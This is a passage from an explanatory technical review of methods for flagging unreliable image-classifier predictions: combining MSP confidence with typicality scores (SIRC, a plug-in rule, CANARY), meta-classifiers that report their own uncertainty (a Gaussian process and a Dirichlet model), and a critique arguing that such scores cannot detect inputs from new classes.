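SIRC, a method by Xia and Bouganis, multiplies the two scores. Narasimhan and colleagues write it in a general form with several constants. If the constant subtracted from the MSP is 1, the highest possible MSP, SIRC rejects an input when

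(1 − MSP) × [1 + exp(−a × typicality − b)] > threshold

The exponential is close to 0 for a typical input, so the score depends almost entirely on the MSP. When an input is unusual, the bracketed term grows and magnifies any uncertainty already reflected in the MSP.

Narasimhan and colleagues add the scores instead. Their "plug-in" rule takes the optimal rule and replaces its unknown quantities with estimates, using 1 − MSP for the error probability and 1/typicality for the density ratio. With the same costs as before, c_in for rejecting an ID input and c_out for accepting an OOD input, it rejects when

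(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − MSP) + c_out / typicality > c_in

Two invented inputs show the difference, with both costs set to 0.2:

| | MSP | SIRC's bracket | SIRC's product | 1/typicality | Plug-in sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but ambiguous | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Unusual but confident | 0.999 | 20 | 0.02 | 5 | 1.00 |

SIRC ranks the unusual input as much safer than the ambiguous one, because the unusual input's 1 − MSP is so close to 0 that multiplying it by 20 still gives a very small number. If rounding makes the MSP exactly 1, the product is 0 however strange the input is. The plug-in rule rejects the unusual input and accepts the ambiguous one.

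The plug-in rule can therefore reject an input for being unusual even when the MSP is high. But a bad typicality score can also do more damage. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the rule comes close to the lowest possible cost if its estimates of the class probabilities and the density ratio are both accurate. ID data can't show whether the density ratio estimate is accurate, so a developer can't use the proof to judge whether a particular typicality score is good enough.

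### Eight tests on ImageNet

Narasimhan and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a pretrained ResNet-101 and no OOD training images. They tried two typicality scores. One measures the residual, the part of an image's feature vector outside the main directions in which ID features vary. The other uses the length of the feature vector.

The figures are the same weighted error rates as in their CIFAR-100 tests, so lower is better:

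| OOD test images | MSP | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| Colorectal (tissue) | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| Places (places) | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| iNaturalist-O (species) | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
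| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |
| Average | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.208 | 0.273 |

With the residual, the plug-in rule had the lowest error on five sets and did worse than the MSP on the other three. SIRC gained less on those five but was never more than 0.002 worse than the MSP. The two methods' averages are almost equal, so a developer who has no idea what inputs will arrive may value SIRC's smaller losses over the plug-in rule's larger gains.

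The choice of typicality score mattered more than the choice between adding and multiplying. With feature length, the plug-in rule did worse than the MSP on all eight sets. The same rule with the same kind of score had beaten the MSP in all 17 of Narasimhan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, where the network was a smaller ResNet. Choosing feature length because of those results would therefore have led to worse performance on ImageNet than using the MSP alone.

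### CANARY

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) presents CANARY, which combines the MSP with a residual more carefully. It is designed to catch confident mistakes under shift and uses ID data for every setting.

Shin and Kim first asked which typicality scores add anything to the MSP. In one experiment on a vision transformer, they measured how unusual an image's residual was, compared either with all training images or only with those of the predicted class. When they used the residual alone, the within-class comparison was better by 5.6 points of AUROC, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined it with the MSP. They attribute this to the MSP already containing most of the information about how well an image fits its class, which makes a second score that measures the same thing largely redundant. They therefore remove the main directions of variation,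 which mostly separate the classes, and work with what remains.

CANARY has four steps:

1. Take the training images that the base classifier gets right and record the features just before its final layer. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA), and remove them. What is left is the residual. For a vision transformer with 768 features, it has 256 dimensions.
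2. For a new image, compute the residual and measure its distance to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Put both signals on the same scale by comparing them with correctly classified validation images. The typicality percentile, t, is the share of those images with a larger distance. The confidence percentile, m, is the share with an MSP no higher than the new image's.
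4. Combine them as w × log m + (1 − w) × log t. Choose the weight w that best separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary validation images.

This amounts to a meta-classifier with two features and one fitted number. Because w lies between 0 and 1, being less typical can never raise an image's score. This rules out failures like the one in the earlier digit example, where rule B gave an unusual combination of features a 99.99% probability of being correct.

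#### Results under covariate shift

Shin and Kim tested five networks on each of 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, 385 settings in all. They measured AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at the network's accuracy, so that a network would not score better just for making fewer mistakes. By this measure, CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 settings. By AUROC, it did so in 379 and never fell behind by more than 0.02 percentage points.

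The improvements were small, though. These are the AUROCs for finding mistakes:

| Network | MSP, ordinary validation images | MSP, average under shift | CANARY, average under shift | Weight on MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.83% | 85.37% | 85.45% | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.57% | 83.89% | 84.01% | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.14% | 85.31% | 85.76% | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 86.07% | 82.98% | 83.77% | 0.80 |
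| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.82% | 83.18% | 84.06% | 0.70 |

The count of 382 is also less impressive than it sounds, because 375 of the settings are artificial corruptions at different strengths. The other ten come from two sets of natural images. ImageNet-R contains renditions of the known classes, and CANARY had its largest gain there, raising EfficientNet-B4's AUROC from 81.3% to 84.1%. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers find unusually hard, ResNet-50's AUROC was 55.4% with the MSP and 55.6% with CANARY. This fits the claim that CANARY was "never worse" than the MSP, but both scores are close to chance.

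In the table, the worse the MSP is at finding ordinary mistakes, the more CANARY improves on it under shift, a pattern that is useful to a developer with only ID data. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of the same transformer that differed only in fine-tuning. CANARY's gain over the MSP under shift was 0.08 points for the version with an MSP AUROC of 87.8% on ordinary images and 0.42 points for the one with 86.5%. The researchers observed the pattern across nine ImageNet networks but did not prove that it holds elsewhere.

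CANARY was also steadier than SIRC in these tests. SIRC with a residual matched or beat the MSP in 289 of the 385 settings, and its AUROC fell by 3.9 points in the worst one. SIRC's residual score measures how unusual an image is for the whole training set, but an image can be ordinary for the training set and still be unusual for the class that the network assigned to it.

#### What the tests leave out

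All of these test sets contain only known classes, as do the two others that Shin and Kim used, ObjectNet and corrupted CIFAR-100. The results therefore concern covariate shift, and CANARY's performance on new classes is unknown.

The weight w gives some reason for doubt, because Shin and Kim tune it on ID mistakes, which are little guide to how much an unusual residual should count for new classes. The residual adds little on ID mistakes, so w ends up at 0.95 for several networks. Suppose a new-class image has a residual more unusual than those of 99.9% of correctly classified images, and an MSP higher than 90% of theirs. With w at 0.95, it gets the same score as an image with an average residual and an MSP at the 65th percentile, so a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions would easily accept it. With w at 0.70, the equivalent MSP is at the 6th percentile, which makes rejection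 much more likely at a moderately strict threshold.

The residual isn't always informative. On two CNNs trained on CIFAR-100, it had an AUROC of only 55–57% for finding mistakes, compared with about 75% on vision transformer features. CANARY's ranking was then almost the same as the MSP's. A score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries did better on both networks. Shin and Kim say the residual is weak because the networks are CNNs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the residual alone reached 72–77% on their three ImageNet CNNs.

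Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a confident mistake if the image is typical of the wrong class. The letter O that the CNN reads as a zero could be such a case, and no choice of w would help.

### Error detectors that report their own uncertainty

The methods so far compute typicality separately. Some meta-classifiers produce it themselves, by reporting how uncertain they are about their own estimate.

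#### A Gaussian process

Qiu and Miikkulainen introduced RED, an error detector, in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2022). A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new input from the values at similar training inputs, and gives a variance that rises as the input becomes less similar to all the training inputs.

For a new input, RED predicts a correction and adds it to the MSP. In training, the target is 1 if the base classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the correction is the target minus the MSP. For example, a wrong prediction with an MSP of 0.9 has a correction of −0.9.

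A toy version with only that one training example shows how this works. Let s be the similarity between the new input and the example, from 0 to 1, and assume a noise variance of 0.1. The predicted correction is then −0.9 × s / 1.1 and the variance is 1 − s² / 1.1. If the new input also has an MSP of 0.9, the results are:

| Similarity | Predicted correction | RED's score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
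| 1 | −0.82 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |

Far from the training data, RED's score falls back to the MSP. This avoids arbitrary extrapolation, which likely caused trouble for the small neural network of 2018. However, a confident prediction on an unfamiliar input keeps its high score, and only the variance indicates that the score may be unreliable.

The variance formula doesn't contain the correction. Apart from the settings that define similarity, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie, regardless of whether the base classifier got them right. The variance is therefore a typicality score that the error detector produces as a by-product.

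RED did well at finding ordinary mistakes. Its average precision for detecting the errors of VGG16, a CNN, on CIFAR-10 was 49.9%, compared with 47.1% for the MSP and 45.8% for ConfidNet. A plain neural network trained to predict correctness from the logits reached 42.1%. Starting from the MSP seems to have been essential, since a Gaussian process without this starting point scored 40.7% on the same CNN and 6.4% on another.

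Qiu and Miikkulainen then tested the variance as an OOD detector, with no OOD examples in training. For each of 125 mostly small datasets from a public repository, they created OOD points from random noise with the same mean and variance as each feature of the real data. The variance detected these points significantly better than the MSP on 101 datasets and significantly worse on 9. In a harder test with real images, they used the same VGG16, with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD images. Average precision for detecting them was 86.3% with the variance and 83.0% with the MSP.

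The improvement on images is much smaller, possibly because RED received only the CNN's ten logits in that experiment. RED gives a low variance to a house number whose logits resemble a training photograph's, however different the two images look.

RED also gives the developer two numbers, a score and a variance, but no rule for combining them. The score is better for detecting ordinary mistakes, and the variance is better for detecting OOD inputs. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest using both at once but leave this to future work. Any such rule would need a weight like those in SIRC and CANARY, and ID mistakes may again be a poor basis for setting it.

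#### A Dirichlet distribution

Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, represented uncertainty differently. Their meta-model attaches small layers to several layers of a frozen base classifier and combines their outputs into one positive number per class, α(k), rather than one probability per class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

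The expected probability of class k is α(k) divided by the total of all the α values. The larger the total, the more confident the meta-model's prediction of those probabilities. With three classes, α = (1, 1, 1) and α = (20, 20, 20) both give each class an expected probability of 1/3. In the first case, the standard deviation around 1/3 is 0.24, so almost any set of probabilities is plausible. In the second, it is 0.06, so the meta-model predicts with fair confidence that the input is ambiguous between the three classes. Softmax outputs can't distinguish these cases, as the example of the digit reader trained without 9s showed.

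Shen and colleagues train the meta-model on the base classifier's own training images and class labels. The training objective rewards high α for the true class and penalises distance from the flat distribution, in which every α is 1. The meta-model learns to classify rather than to predict correctness, but its uncertainty can be used to predict whether the base classifier is right.

They found that the usual method of stopping training when validation loss starts to rise didn't work well, because it favours accuracy over good uncertainty estimates. For OOD detection, they added noise to copies of the validation images, treated the copies as OOD, and stopped training when the meta-model was best at telling them from the originals.

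The meta-model needs no additional dataset, but how long it trains depends on one kind of artificial OOD input, the noisy copies. These act much like the known unknowns of the previous section, except that they affect only when training stops. A stopping point chosen using noise may work poorly when the OOD inputs are letters or photographs of unfamiliar objects.

In an illustration with a small CNN trained on MNIST digits, the meta-model gave much more concentrated distributions for a digit than for a picture of clothing. The contrast was clearer when the meta-model used two layers of the CNN than when it used either alone. Shen and colleagues argue that an OOD image is unlikely to resemble ID images at every level, from simple shapes to complex ones. They also report better results than competing methods on several larger image benchmarks, for both OOD inputs and ordinary mistakes.

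The method's α values come from a neural network, so nothing forces their total to be low far from the training data. The Gaussian process avoids this weakness.

### The objection that these scores measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rejects detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID classes. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs, for example, learns whatever features distinguish the two, and an airplane may happen to have the features of a dog. The airplane would then get a low uncertainty score, because the label "dog" is clear, and a small feature distance, because its features resemble those of training images, but neither is evidence that the image came from the training distribution.

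They tested a case like this with a ResNet-18 trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes. It had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and when they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. A standard distance score, which compares an image's features with the average for each class, had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting the dogs.

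Larger networks learn more features, but this improves OOD detection only slowly. Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images, which a developer without OOD data couldn't do. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this "oracle" fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new classes. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

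A bigger loss came from not knowing which features to use. Distance scores improved by more than 10 points on average when Li and colleagues kept only the most relevant directions in feature space, but finding those directions required OOD images. The best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. CANARY's fixed rule of removing the 512 main directions is therefore a guess for new classes, even if it works under covariate shift.

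#### Do two scores or better uncertainty help?

Li and colleagues also tested combining a confidence score with a typicality score, by normalising the MSP and the distance score and summing them. This helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on two other OOD sets. Both scores are calculated from the same features, so both fail if the features of ID and OOD images overlap.

A separate argument against methods based on uncertainty about a model's parameters is that this uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the amount of in-distribution data grows, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs remain just as likely to arrive. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer, more training data made OOD detection worse.

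This argument is less convincing against a Gaussian process like RED. If a new input has no similarity to any training example, the predicted variance stays at its maximum however many training examples there are. But RED then works as a distance score, so the argument about overlapping features applies instead.

Even a perfect model of the ID data isn't the best possible OOD detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the ID data, values count as more likely to be OOD the further they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Counting only higher values as more likely to be OOD gives 92.1%, the best possible, but a model of the ID data that ranked values this way would be badly wrong.

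The same example can support using typicality scores. If the OOD values had been centred on −2, the perfect ID model would still have an AUROC of 85.5%, while the rule about large values would drop to 7.9%. A developer who doesn't know where OOD inputs will fall can use the typicality score to avoid the risk of a very low AUROC, at the expense of a few points. The score works here because the OOD values differ from most ID values on the one feature being measured, whereas the dogs and cats did not.

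#### Whether the prediction is right

A defender of correctness meta-classifiers could reply that the user wants to know whether the prediction is right and doesn't need to know where the input came from. Narasimhan and colleagues set up their problem similarly, grouping misclassified ID inputs with OOD inputs and separating both from correctly classified ID inputs.

This reply deals with part of the objection. Li and colleagues point out that many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network is rightly uncertain about them. On these photographs, uncertainty scores separated ID from OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Flagging such a photograph is a false alarm for an OOD detector but may be justified for a meta-classifier, because the network's answer is more likely to differ from the single label counted as correct.

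The reply also applies to covariate shift, where the prediction may still be right. Li and colleagues themselves say that many applications should handle mild shifts of this kind instead of flagging them.

Predicting whether the classifier is wrong, instead of whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), doesn't help with new classes, because every prediction on them is wrong. In Li and colleagues' tests of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, uncertainty scores with a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. If a classifier that wasn't trained on airplanes confidently labels one as a dog, Li and colleagues would count it as a missed OOD input, and a meta-classifier would count it as a missed error. Detecting it requires the same missing information either way.
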